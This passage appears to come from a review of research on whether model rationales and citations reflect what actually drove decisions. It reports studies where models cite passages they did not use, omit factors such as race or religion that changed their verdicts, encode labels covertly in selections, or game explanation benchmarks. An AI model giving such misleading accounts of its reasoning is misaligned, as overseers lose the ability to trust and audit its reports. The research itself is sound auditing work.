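cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches),

where a switch is a point at which a selected word stands next to an unselected one. The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term makes it favour phrases over scattered words.

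An invented nine-word review reads "pours a pleasant ruby red but tastes of cardboard". The writer rated the appearance 0.9 out of 1. In this example, λ₁ is 0.01 and λ₂ is 0.02.

| Selected words | Predicted rating | Squared error | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pleasant ruby red | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| pleasant, red | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
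| cardboard | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| the whole review | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Training pushes the selector towards "pleasant ruby red", which has the lowest loss. But if λ₁ were 0.005, the whole review would have a loss of 0.045 and the phrase 0.065, so the selector would learn to mark everything. The length of a rationale therefore depends partly on penalty settings that the developer chose.

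In tests on reviews with human labels, 96% of the words selected for appearance came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. But the two networks are hard to train together. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the selector tended to mark either the whole text or nothing. On one collection of movie-review sentences, the same design scored from 0.47 to 0.84 over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

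Jain and colleagues' own system, FRESH, trains its parts separately:

1. A first model learns to classify the full texts. The researchers then compute a score for how important each word was to it.
2. The system keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous stretch, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. A new classifier learns the task from these extracts and never receives the rest.

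The guarantee holds even if the importance scores are inaccurate. Poor scores will produce poor extracts, and the new classifier will make more mistakes, but it will still have only the extracts to work from. The cut has to happen before the classifier reads anything, because modern networks mix information between words as they process a text, and the internal representation of one word can carry information about all the others.

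FRESH lost little accuracy on some tasks. With 30% of each movie review, it scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.95 for a model that had the full text. On a task about the results of medical trials, it scored 0.68 with 10% of each abstract, compared with 0.73 for the full-text model. The score fell more on short movie-review sentences, from 0.90 to 0.81.

A correct prediction from an extract doesn't show that the extract was more informative than other parts of the text. Jain and colleagues also gave the extracts to people, who judged 92% of the movie reviews correctly from FRESH's continuous extracts and 84% from random stretches of the same length. On questions about short passages, they answered 69% correctly from FRESH's extracts and 65% from random stretches.

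This design gives a stronger guarantee than choosing passages before writing, because no other part of the document reaches the predictor. A moderator who knows that the predictor received a single sentence can rule out the rest of the comment as a direct input. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the system chose the extract or how the predictor used it. The predictor's output also depends on its weights, so it could return the most common label whatever the extract contains.

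### When the selector has already decided

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the selector can make the decision itself and pass it to the predictor through the words it selects. The paper illustrates this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A classifier wrongly labels the review negative because "Iran" often occurred in negative texts in its training data. If the review were about Hawaii, the label would be positive. People who mark rationales by hand would avoid marking "Iran", and a selector trained to imitate them will avoid it too. It marks "disappointed" instead, and the predictor returns "negative".

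The predictor received only "disappointed", so the rationale meets the usual standard of faithfulness. But the selector picked that word because "Iran" had already led it to favour a negative label. An auditor would think the model had simply misjudged one word and would miss its prejudice against Iran.

The selection can also encode the label. A selector could mark words near the start of a text for one label and near the end for another, or include commas for one and full stops for the other. The predictor could read the label from this pattern regardless of what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. Joint training doesn't rule it out, because a code that lowers the prediction error also lowers the training loss.

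To test for such patterns, they trained a separate classifier to predict each system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On long movie reviews, its accuracy was 69% for the design of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH, compared with 50% for random guessing. On news stories in four categories, its accuracy was 41% and 35%, respectively, compared with 25% for random guessing. The numbers of punctuation marks and capital letters in the selected text also carried some information about the decision.

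As Jacovi and Goldberg note, these results show that the patterns contain a signal, but not that any predictor used it. The signal may have a harmless cause, since an honest selector will produce different patterns for the two labels if angry reviewers tend to put their verdict in the first line and happy ones in the last. FRESH's lower figures fit the idea that separate training gives the networks less opportunity to develop a code. Separate training doesn't solve the Iran problem, though, because FRESH chooses its words with a model already trained to classify the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg think a selector could act as an honest summarizer only if it had no access to the final task, and no system they knew of met that condition.

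The same objection applies to language models that mark passages before they write. A pretrained model's selection depends on what it learned in training and on the question, which indicates what the passages will be used for.

The proposed remedy, predict-select-verify, explicitly makes the decision before selecting a span. The predictor labels the full text, then a selector looks for a span, and the system accepts the span only if the same predictor gives it the same label. The span serves as evidence for a decision already made, so the design no longer implies that the span produced the decision. Anyone who can run the predictor can repeat the check. Accuracy doesn't drop, because the decision comes from the full text.

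This guarantee is narrow. Many spans may pass the check, and "disappointed" could be one of them, so the reader might still not learn about "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a contrastive step. The user picks the label they had expected and a span they think supports it. If the predictor assigns the expected label to that span, the system searches for the shortest addition that restores the predictor's original label. For the film review, a user might start from "interesting movie" and discover that adding "Iran" turns the label negative.

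They tried an automatic version on a news classifier that had filed a business story about faulty Siemens phones under science and technology. Without the headline, the classifier would have chosen business. Adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to restore the wrong label. Someone fixing the classifier would learn more from this than from a span that merely fits the wrong label.

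### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Predict-select-verify gives a yes or no answer. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets with rationales marked by people, came with numerical measures for judging rationales, and two of them have become standard. Let *x* be the full text, *r* the span and *y* the label that the model gives to the full text. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, write the measures as

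sufficiency = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *r*),

comprehensiveness = *p*(*y* | *x*) − *p*(*y* | *x* without *r*).

Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when it receives only the span, so lower is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the model receives everything except the span, so higher is better.

Suppose a model gives the Iran review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The measures below use invented figures for the other inputs.

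| Span | *p* with only the span | Sufficiency | *p* without the span | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| disappointed | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Iran | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Iran, disappointed | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

"Disappointed" is a good rationale by the measure of sufficiency. But its comprehensiveness is only 0.10, which means that deleting the word barely changes the model's prediction, and an auditor who sees that value knows to look for another cause. As with any deletion test, though, a low value can also mean that the span was redundant.

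On movie reviews, *This Reads Like That* (Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a sufficiency of 5.8 percentage points and a comprehensiveness of 19.1 for the design of Lei and colleagues. The selected words were nearly enough for the prediction on their own, but so was much of the remaining text. The paper's own classifier, which compares a review with typical training sentences, scored 2.6 and 52.9. Part of its lead may come from how it selects words. It removes them one at a time to find those that matter most to the comparison, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

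Developers can also train directly for good scores on both measures. Chan and colleagues add the measures to the quantity that training minimizes, along with a term for how closely the spans resemble those that people mark. The classifier can then read the full text, which avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from hiding most of it. SelfCite, a method for language models, trains citations with similar quantities. The resemblance term is more contentious. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it an ethical problem to train for explanations that people find convincing, because users want to understand a decision even when it is wrong, and a convincing explanation may hide the mistake. In the Iran example, imitating human choices led the selector to "disappointed".

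Good values on the two measures don't guarantee a good explanation either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes adding a component that detects whether words have been removed from an input, so the model can respond differently when they have. On the medical-trial task, comprehensiveness for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's score on the task itself stayed at 58.2. An auditor who receives these values from a developer therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, or to test it with alterations the developer didn't anticipate.

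Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use the two ideas to find spans for a classifier that somebody has already trained. Their method, MaRC, gives every word a weight between 0 and 1. It blends each word with an uninformative filler, so that a word with weight 1 stays as it is and a word with weight 0 almost disappears. It then adjusts the weights to meet several aims at once:

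- the words that remain should make the classifier confident of its label,
- the words that MaRC has masked should not,
- few words should remain, and
- neighbouring words should have similar weights.

The last aim produces phrases instead of isolated words. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that a reader needs the context of a word like "good", if only to see that "not" doesn't come before it.

Like predict-select-verify, MaRC explains the classifier that people use, without training a replacement, and it can't influence the decision because it runs afterwards. But the search for high scores isn't guaranteed to reach them. It also feeds the classifier half-blended words that never occur in real text, and networks can behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise and favour smooth weights to limit this. The search also needs access to the network's internal calculations,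 which outside auditors of commercial models usually lack.

### Tasks that need more than a span

All the span-only designs assume that the input contains a stretch of text from which the answer follows. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that this holds for information extraction, such as finding a trial's result in an abstract, but often fails for tasks that need reasoning or general knowledge. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". No words in the question state the answer, so a person explaining it would add a fact, such as that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time.

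They tested whether a model could predict answers from such written reasons without seeing the question. One model received the answer options and a reason written by a person, and another also received the question. On commonsense questions with three options, accuracy was 84.8% without the question and 90.4% with it. With five options, it was 68.6% and 80.8%. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the difference was only about one percentage point, probably because the people who wrote those reasons were told to make them self-contained.

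The experiment used free-text reasons, so it tests the two-stage design and not the quality of spans. Part of the loss can also be avoided simply by letting the predictor keep the question. FRESH does this on tasks that come with a question and shortens only the document. But if the document lacks a needed fact, the predictor still has to rely on its weights.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that reasons written before the answer were less useful. When a separate model that hadn't learned the answers wrote the reason, a predictor that read it got 53.5% of the three-option questions right. When one model produced the answer and the reason together, the same predictor got 62.0% right from the reason. This is a dilemma for designers because a reason is less useful if the model supplying it hasn't worked out the answer, but a model that has may have made its decision before giving the reason,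 as with the selector that marked "disappointed".

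## Experiments in which a model must quote the evidence for its decision

Most chatbots read a whole document and quote part of it on request, so their quotations lack the guarantees of a span-only design and may have played no part in the decision. If bad quotations tend to accompany bad decisions, however, an auditor can still treat a bad quotation as a reason to check the decision.

### Internal and external faithfulness

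Elbakian and Carton call this property external faithfulness, by analogy with external validity in experimental design. They did not measure internal faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the process behind the decision.

External faithfulness is a tendency across many decisions. Suppose a model removes 100 comments, 20 of them wrongly, and its quotation fails to support the removal in 15 of the 20 wrong cases and 10 of the 80 right ones. A moderator who rechecks those 25 removals will find 15 of the 20 mistakes, whatever caused them, but will miss the other five because their quotations are convincing.

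### Five datasets with marked evidence

Elbakian and Carton tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro under seven conditions, using 300 items from each of five datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify the correct label. In two conditions, the model gave only a label, with or without worked examples in the prompt. In two more, it also quoted its evidence, either before or after the label. In the last three, the prompt contained the document along with the marked passages, the marked passages without the document, or the document with those passages removed.

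The table lists GPT-4's percentages first and Gemini's second. A quoting failure means that none of the model's quotations matched the document. The accuracy columns compare two kinds of prompts, those that had worked examples and did not ask for quotations, and those that lacked the marked passages.

| Dataset | Task | Quoting failures | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
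| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a paragraph true? | 2.0 / 2.3 | 89 / 89 | 66 / 67 |
| SciFact | Does an abstract support or contradict a claim? | 0.3 / 0.0 | 84 / 82 | 63 / 59 |
| WikiAttack | Does a comment contain a personal attack? | 0.0 / 4.3 | 78 / 70 | 53 / 56 |
| Evidence Inference | Which of two treatments did better in a trial? | 40.3 / 25.0 | 81 / 77 | 72 / 70 |
| HealthFC | Does a medical review support a health claim? | 15.3 / 0.3 | 73 / 79 | 68 / 69 |

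Quoting failures were common mainly on long documents, for which Elbakian and Carton used a different version of GPT-4. Software can easily detect these failures, so they can serve as a warning, but the later results exclude them. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4's 89% accuracy when it quotes first covers only the 179 articles with a valid quotation, of which it got 159 right. Comparing that figure with the 81% accuracy on all 300 articles is therefore not a fair test of whether quoting helps.

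Removing the marked passages lowered accuracy on every dataset, so the models' answers depended on those passages to some extent. Part of the drop occurred because if a comment is no longer an attack once its insult is removed, a model that says so is still marked wrong. The drop was smaller on the two medical datasets with long documents, where other passages often contain the same finding.

To score the quotations, Elbakian and Carton compared them with the marked passages. Precision is the share of the quoted text that people had marked, recall is the share of the marked text that the model quoted, and

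F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GPT-4's average scores, with the quotation before the label, were as follows.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | F1, right / wrong | Recall, right / wrong | Precision, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 41 of 294 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.63 |
| SciFact | 50 of 299 | 0.76 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.12 |
| WikiAttack | 77 of 300 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.18 |
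| Evidence Inference | 20 of 179 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.48 |
| HealthFC | 55 of 254 | 0.37 / 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.36 |

Gemini showed similar gaps in F1 on SciFact and WikiAttack, and negligible gaps on the other datasets. However, some of its F1 figures can't be right if F1, precision and recall were averaged over the same items. On Evidence Inference, its F1 for correct labels is 0.83, but F1 can't exceed the mean of precision and recall, which are 0.63 and 0.61. Gemini's precision was lower for wrong labels than for correct ones on all five datasets.

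### Items with no marked evidence

The large gaps on SciFact and WikiAttack may come largely from items in which people marked nothing, which would make them weaker evidence for external faithfulness than they appear. If a SciFact abstract has no bearing on the claim, the right label is "no info" and there is no passage to mark. A model that wrongly answers "support" must still quote something, and its quote has a precision of zero. Recall is undefined when no passage is marked, and scoring programs often set it to 1. If many of the errors were on such items, recall would stay near its usual level and precision would be close to zero, as in the table.

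Elbakian and Carton interpret the pattern differently, concluding that on SciFact the model usually finds the right evidence and then adds extra text that misleads it. That would explain the averages only if GPT-4 quoted roughly six times as much text as people had marked, which is a lot for an abstract. In WikiAttack, people marked text only in comments that are attacks, so a harmless comment that the model flags as an attack has the same effect on the scores. Elbakian and Carton don't report separate scores for items with and without marks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

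Because people marked evidence in MultiRC and Evidence Inference regardless of the label, these datasets give better estimates of how much can be learned from a bad quotation. The gaps in GPT-4's F1 are modest, at 0.12 for MultiRC and 0.24 for Evidence Inference, and the second is based on 20 errors.

The items without marks still matter in practice. When a model flags a harmless comment and quotes it, as in the barbecue example, the moderator can see that the quotation contains no attack. There is no such warning when the model overlooks evidence and quotes nothing. In one SciFact item, the claim is that gene expression hardly varies between genetically identical cells, but the abstract begins by stating that such cells can look and behave very differently. GPT-4 answered "no info" and returned an empty list of quotations, so an auditor would have to read the abstract to find the contradiction.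 When the prompt contained only the marked sentence, GPT-4 gave the right label.

Low overlap between a model's quotations and the evidence humans marked isn't always a fault. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 missed much of the marked evidence in 50 articles, yet it labelled 38 of them correctly both with the marked passages supplied and with them removed, so it could evidently rely on other text. In practice, an auditor has no marks to compare with and has to judge whether the quotation supports the label.

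### Newer models

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are several generations old. The closest recent counterpart is *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), in which models read 123 contracts, decided whether each contract supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 fixed statements, and quoted the relevant clauses. The evidence scores cover only the 1,188 contract-statement pairs for which people had marked clauses, which avoids the problem with SciFact.

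Accuracy and evidence scores were only weakly related across six systems. GPT-5.2 reached 80.8% accuracy with an evidence F1 of 0.493. An untrained 9-billion-parameter model had the same evidence score at 74.7% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher evidence score than GPT-5.2 but lower accuracy. A buyer therefore can't rely on accuracy to pick a system that quotes evidence well. But the comparison is between systems, so it doesn't show whether one system's badly supported verdicts are the wrong ones, which is what an auditor wants to know.

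Nayakanti and colleagues also found a link between label and score, but in the opposite direction from the one in SciFact. A model that wrongly answers "not mentioned" returns no quotation, so it gets no credit for evidence. When they trained the small model on correct verdicts without any marked clauses, accuracy rose to 89.6% and evidence F1 to 0.564. They suggest that the model could already find the clauses and quoted them more often because its verdicts had improved. A clean test of the warning would compare right and wrong labels only where people had marked evidence and the model had quoted some.

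A good combined score for answers and evidence also doesn't show whether a system used the evidence to reach its answers. In *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, Chen and Li (2026) kept a fact-checking system's answers to 7,890 claims and replaced only the evidence submitted with them. The share of claims with both a correct answer and complete evidence rose from 32.4% to 40.3%, although the new evidence had no part in producing the answers.

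Agreement with the evidence people mark can improve while internal faithfulness gets worse. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit a text so that their own decision would change. Larger models succeeded more often, and their edits fell more often on evidence that people had marked. But prompts that guided the model with rationales brought the edits closer to the human marks and made them less likely to change the decision.

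Newer systems also leave some claims without exact support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested systems that used a set of medical guidelines to answer clinical questions. Each factual claim needed a word-for-word quotation from the source that fully supported the claim by itself. The best systems, such as GPT-5.4, provided one for about 75% of claims.

### Citing a field and depending on it

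Even when a quotation matches the human marks, the model may not have used it. *CARAT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared citations with the effect of removing the cited material. Its 27-billion-parameter model answered questions about crystals from an input divided into labelled fields. One type of question asks which chemical element is most common among the nearest neighbours of an atom's position. The input contains a link from that position to an equivalent one, a reference to the equivalent position, and a list of its neighbours with their elements.

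Wu and colleagues removed these fields step by step. Accuracy on this type of question fell by 2.2 percentage points without the links, 5.0 points without the links and references, and 45.6 points without the links, references and neighbour lists.

They then trained the model to write out its steps before answering. For 1,900 questions of several types, they counted how many entries from the neighbour list the model cited in those steps and checked whether a correct answer became wrong without the list. This happened more often when the model had cited more entries, with a correlation of 0.295 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.342).

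The correlation is real but weak, accounting for about 9% of the variation. Some of it may come from how the test works. Only some types of question need the neighbour list, and those will tend to have both more citations and more failures. Also, only a correct answer can become wrong, so any tendency to cite more when the answer is right would raise the correlation.

Invented citations did signal that an answer was more likely to be wrong. Software can detect them because each citation names a field, and it can check whether that field exists. The model answered 47% of questions correctly when all its citations were genuine and 25% when it had invented at least one. In one case, the neighbours were all cobalt, and the model cited them and answered cobalt. Without the list of neighbours, it cited oxygen neighbours that were not in the input and answered oxygen.

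Each of the original questions had only one neighbour list, so the model could find it without following the link. Wu and colleagues built new questions with four lists, each giving a different answer, in which only the link showed which list to use. The version of the model without training in written steps reported the link in 97% of cases, always correctly. But when they redirected the link and left everything else unchanged, it gave the same answer in 95.6% of 882 pairs, which showed that it had copied the link into its output without using it to choose a list.

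A separate model overcame this limit after training on questions of this kind. It reached 99.8% accuracy, which fell to 23.4% when the link was missing. The two models' citations could look alike, and only redirecting the links revealed the difference.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't rule out explanations made up after the fact. If the model fails without the list, it needed the list, but it didn't necessarily use it as its text described. The results also come from one family of models and from tidy labelled fields, where deleting a fact is much easier than in ordinary prose.

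### Justifications modelled on legal writing

A quotation doesn't explain how the passage leads to the decision. Lawyers deal with this by following a fixed order: conclusion, rule, explanation, analysis, conclusion. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, turned this convention and a similar military one into a prompt with four headed parts:

1. The model states its answer.
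2. It lists two or three specific facts from the source text.
3. It explains how each fact supports the answer.
4. It restates the answer with the main evidence.

The result combines linked evidence with a reasoning trace, so an auditor can check the listed facts against the source and then judge the argument built on them. Qian and colleagues draw on a distinction from legal theory between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. They don't present the result as an account of how the model found its answer.

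Four models with 12 to 14 billion parameters answered 1,618 yes-or-no questions from law, medicine and finance. Average accuracy was 83.9% with the structured prompt, 80.9% when the models gave only an answer, and 78.6% with ordinary chain of thought. On 94 questions about hearsay evidence, accuracy with the structured prompt was only 54.5%, little better than guessing.

The evidence instructions contributed less to accuracy than the layout instructions. Accuracy fell to 79.6% without the instructions on facts, terminology and analysis, and to 51.0% without those on stating and separating the answer. In the second case, accuracy on the financial questions was 35.1%, well below chance, which suggests the scoring program may have failed to find some of the answers. The figure therefore probably exaggerates the layout's effect on the models' judgment.

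Qian and colleagues also scored the justifications on six measures, each of which had a correlation of between 0.20 and 0.42 with correct answers. The measures detect surface features, such as a heading for the conclusion, numbers, or phrases like "according to". None of them tests whether a listed fact is true or appears in the source, so a justification can get full marks with invented evidence. Qian and colleagues warn that the format may make wrong answers more persuasive. The prompt asks only for facts. If it required an exact quotation for each one, software could check the quotations against the source by string matching.

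### Factors the quotation leaves out

Accurate quotations and a sound argument can't reveal a factor that the model used but didn't cite. Suppose a screening model rejects a job applicant and quotes the line "no experience with cloud systems". The line is in the résumé and counts against the applicant. But the model might have accepted the same résumé under another name and quoted "eight years in network administration". Both decisions would have good evidence, and neither quotation would include the name that changed the outcome.

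Elbakian and Carton ask the model for the parts of the document that support the label. Because a name doesn't support a decision to reject anyone, this instruction encourages the model to leave out a name that tipped its decision, and the model can do so while following the instruction perfectly.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that were identical except for names and pronouns suggesting different races and genders, and told them not to discriminate. When the prompt included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Neither appeared as a factor in the model's free-text reasoning.

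*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that were identical except for one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, explaining that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A link to the ratio would have been accurate both times, but it would not have explained why the decisions differed. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

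Models sometimes cite the factors that influence their decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and they set aside the results for many combinations of model and factor because the model had openly cited the factor. In the hint experiments on reasoning traces, models also mentioned the hint in some cases and omitted it in others. But when a model doesn't mention a factor, an auditor with only a single decision can't tell whether the factor affected it.

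All these experiments used free-text explanations. Nobody seems to have tested quotations directly. In such a test, a model would judge pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and give exact quotations to support each decision. Researchers would then check the quotations wherever the decision changed. Requiring exact quotations might help a little because a model can't reword a quoted line to suit its decision, though it can still choose a different line.

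A developer can prevent some omissions by removing the omitted factor from the input. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of five models in a Japanese setting, removing applicants' names eliminated nearly all of female applicants' advantage, whereas instructing the models to ignore name and gender did not. But removal works only for factors the developer knows about and can isolate. When Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges.

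## Experiments that alter the sources to see whether a citation was used

In the crystal experiments, Wu and colleagues had to redirect a link and rerun the model to tell whether the model used it. Other researchers have made similar changes to the passages in retrieval-augmented generation. To test what the citation marker responds to, they use planting, which means copying a few words of the answer into a passage that doesn't support it and checking whether the citation moves there. To test where a value in the answer comes from, they use substitution, replacing a fact throughout the passages with a false one and checking whether the answer changes too. Both methods need control over the documents in the prompt but no access to the model's internals, so outsiders can run them on many commercial models.

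### Planting words from the answer

Wallat and colleagues ran the planting test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to write answers with citations. The questions came from real users, and the prompt contained five Wikipedia passages for each. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and cites documents for individual statements.
2. The researchers copy one cited statement, without its context, to the end of another document.
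3. The model answers the same question again with the altered document in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that statement.

The copied statements averaged only two to four tokens. A typical one is "Emperor penguin", from an answer about the biggest penguin. Those two words at the end of an unrelated document are not evidence about the size of penguins, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore them.

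Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues concluded that post-rationalization is probably common.

Only 63% to 70% of new answers repeated the original statement, and the 12% figure is 116 of 936 such answers. The large gap between random and relevant documents suggests that the planted words were not the only cause. A relevant document may already have partly supported the statement, or the model may have been close to citing it anyway. Wallat and colleagues don't report how often the model would have cited these documents without the planted words.

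The experiment in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) does not establish the paper's claim, also made in the 2024 version, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the highest of three and comes from runs in which the researchers had planted text to attract the citation.

### The Heath Ledger case and the missing control

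Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article on Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode, "Christmas with the Joker", and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the prompt.

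To find out how often the planted words cause such a move, Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which the model receives the same passages without those words. The attributable rate is

*P*(model cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(model cites the passage | no words planted).

For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the researchers had set the model to pick the most probable token at every step, so it writes its original answer again, which did not cite the passage for this claim. For passages taken from a different question, the researchers had to measure the control rate. When such a passage contained no planted words, the model and three others based on it cited the passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

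The table gives the attributable rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of questions.

| Dataset | Source of passages | Relevant, uncited passage | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% | 2.1% |

On Natural Questions and HAGRID, the citations for about one claim in seven moved to a passage with four planted words. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, but answers there were also longer, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether the length or the type of text caused the difference.

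The control also shows that one high citation rate is misleading as evidence of severe post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence, the new answer cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. They had chosen these passages because the model cited them, so the control rate was 100%, and planting lowered it by 10 to 21 percentage points. The rate fell because any change to the prompt can alter an answer, and a rate of 100% can only go down.

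The mistake is to count a citation anywhere in the answer. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence they had taken the words from, the control rate was almost zero and the attributable rate was 11% to 20%. Three of those four estimates are based on fewer than 50 questions each.

### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to find correct answers improves its citations. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, each trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. During this training, the model searches, reads and answers, and receives a reward when its final answer matches a reference. Because the agents started from the original model's weights, any difference between them and the original comes from the later training.

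The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's. Across twelve comparisons, the agents' attributable rate ranged from 1.6 points below the original model's to 4.3 points above it. Only one difference was statistically significant, a 3.0-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth. This is unsurprising because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward for its answer.

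The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. That rules out a large improvement on Wikipedia questions, but the original model's rates there were between 9% and 15%, so training could have reduced them by a third or more without the study clearly detecting it. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' searches and gave every model the same five passages. The agents may cite differently when they choose what to read.

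Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. This could teach the model to ignore stray fragments without teaching it to cite the passage it used.

### What a moved citation shows

The Heath Ledger case shows that a citation marker can point to a passage that contributed little or nothing to the answer. This fits *How Do LLMs Cite?*, which found that one 8-billion-parameter model decides whether to cite largely by matching names, in a process that can run in parallel with answering. But a moved citation doesn't show that the answer came from memory. Passage 1 was in the prompt both times, and the answer never changed. The model could have taken the name from passage 1 in both runs, or from its weights in both runs, and the test would have given the same result.

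Khan and Bhuyan mention a more charitable interpretation, that a model citing passage 4 may have been following instructions. Their prompt told it to use only the numbered passages, and after planting, passage 4 did contain words from the answer. The passage still supports the answer poorly, because an unfinished sentence about Ledger at the end of a cartoon summary gives no information about the film. In other cases the planted words may complete a passage that was already close to supporting the claim. For 186 of the 499 Natural Questions items, all five passages came from the same document, so the citation could move only between parts of one source. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how many of the moved citations this interpretation could explain. It applies less to the rates for passages from other questions, which are lower.

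The test also misses many post-rationalized citations. If a model answers "Berlin" from memory and then looks for the passage that best supports it, it will cite the document that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. Adding "Berlin" to an unrelated passage may not change that choice. If it doesn't, the citation passes the test even though the document had no influence on the answer. The share of moved citations is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share that models attach after the fact.

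Citations can also shift when no passage contains misleading text. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, had an agent built on GPT-5.4 search the web to answer everyday questions. They found 113 usable pairs of pages that the same search had returned and that supported the same fact. They made two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings, lists or tables, and had a second model check that the facts matched. Then they reran only the final answer, keeping the rest of the search record fixed.

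The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer on average, while the total number of citations didn't rise. In one pair, two pages from the same publisher stated that a passport must be valid for six months. The answers never cited the altered page when it was in prose but cited it several times when it was structured, and they cited the other page every time. Across all pairs, the effect on whether the answer cited the page at all was 4.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, but the number of citations a page receives clearly depends on more than the facts it contributes.

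Commercial models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers, which complicates any test that compares two runs. When Selvam and Ghosh generated 120 answers a second time from identical prompts, the decision whether to cite the page changed in 15% of them. A researcher who had planted words before the second run could have mistaken some of those changes for an effect of those words. Khan and Bhuyan avoided the problem by removing the randomness, but researchers who can't do that need to repeat both the altered and the unaltered runs.

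### Replacing a fact in every passage

Abbas and colleagues tested the answer instead of the marker, using a substitution method that other researchers had introduced in 2021 to study conflicts between documents and memory. They proceed as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
2. The researchers find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
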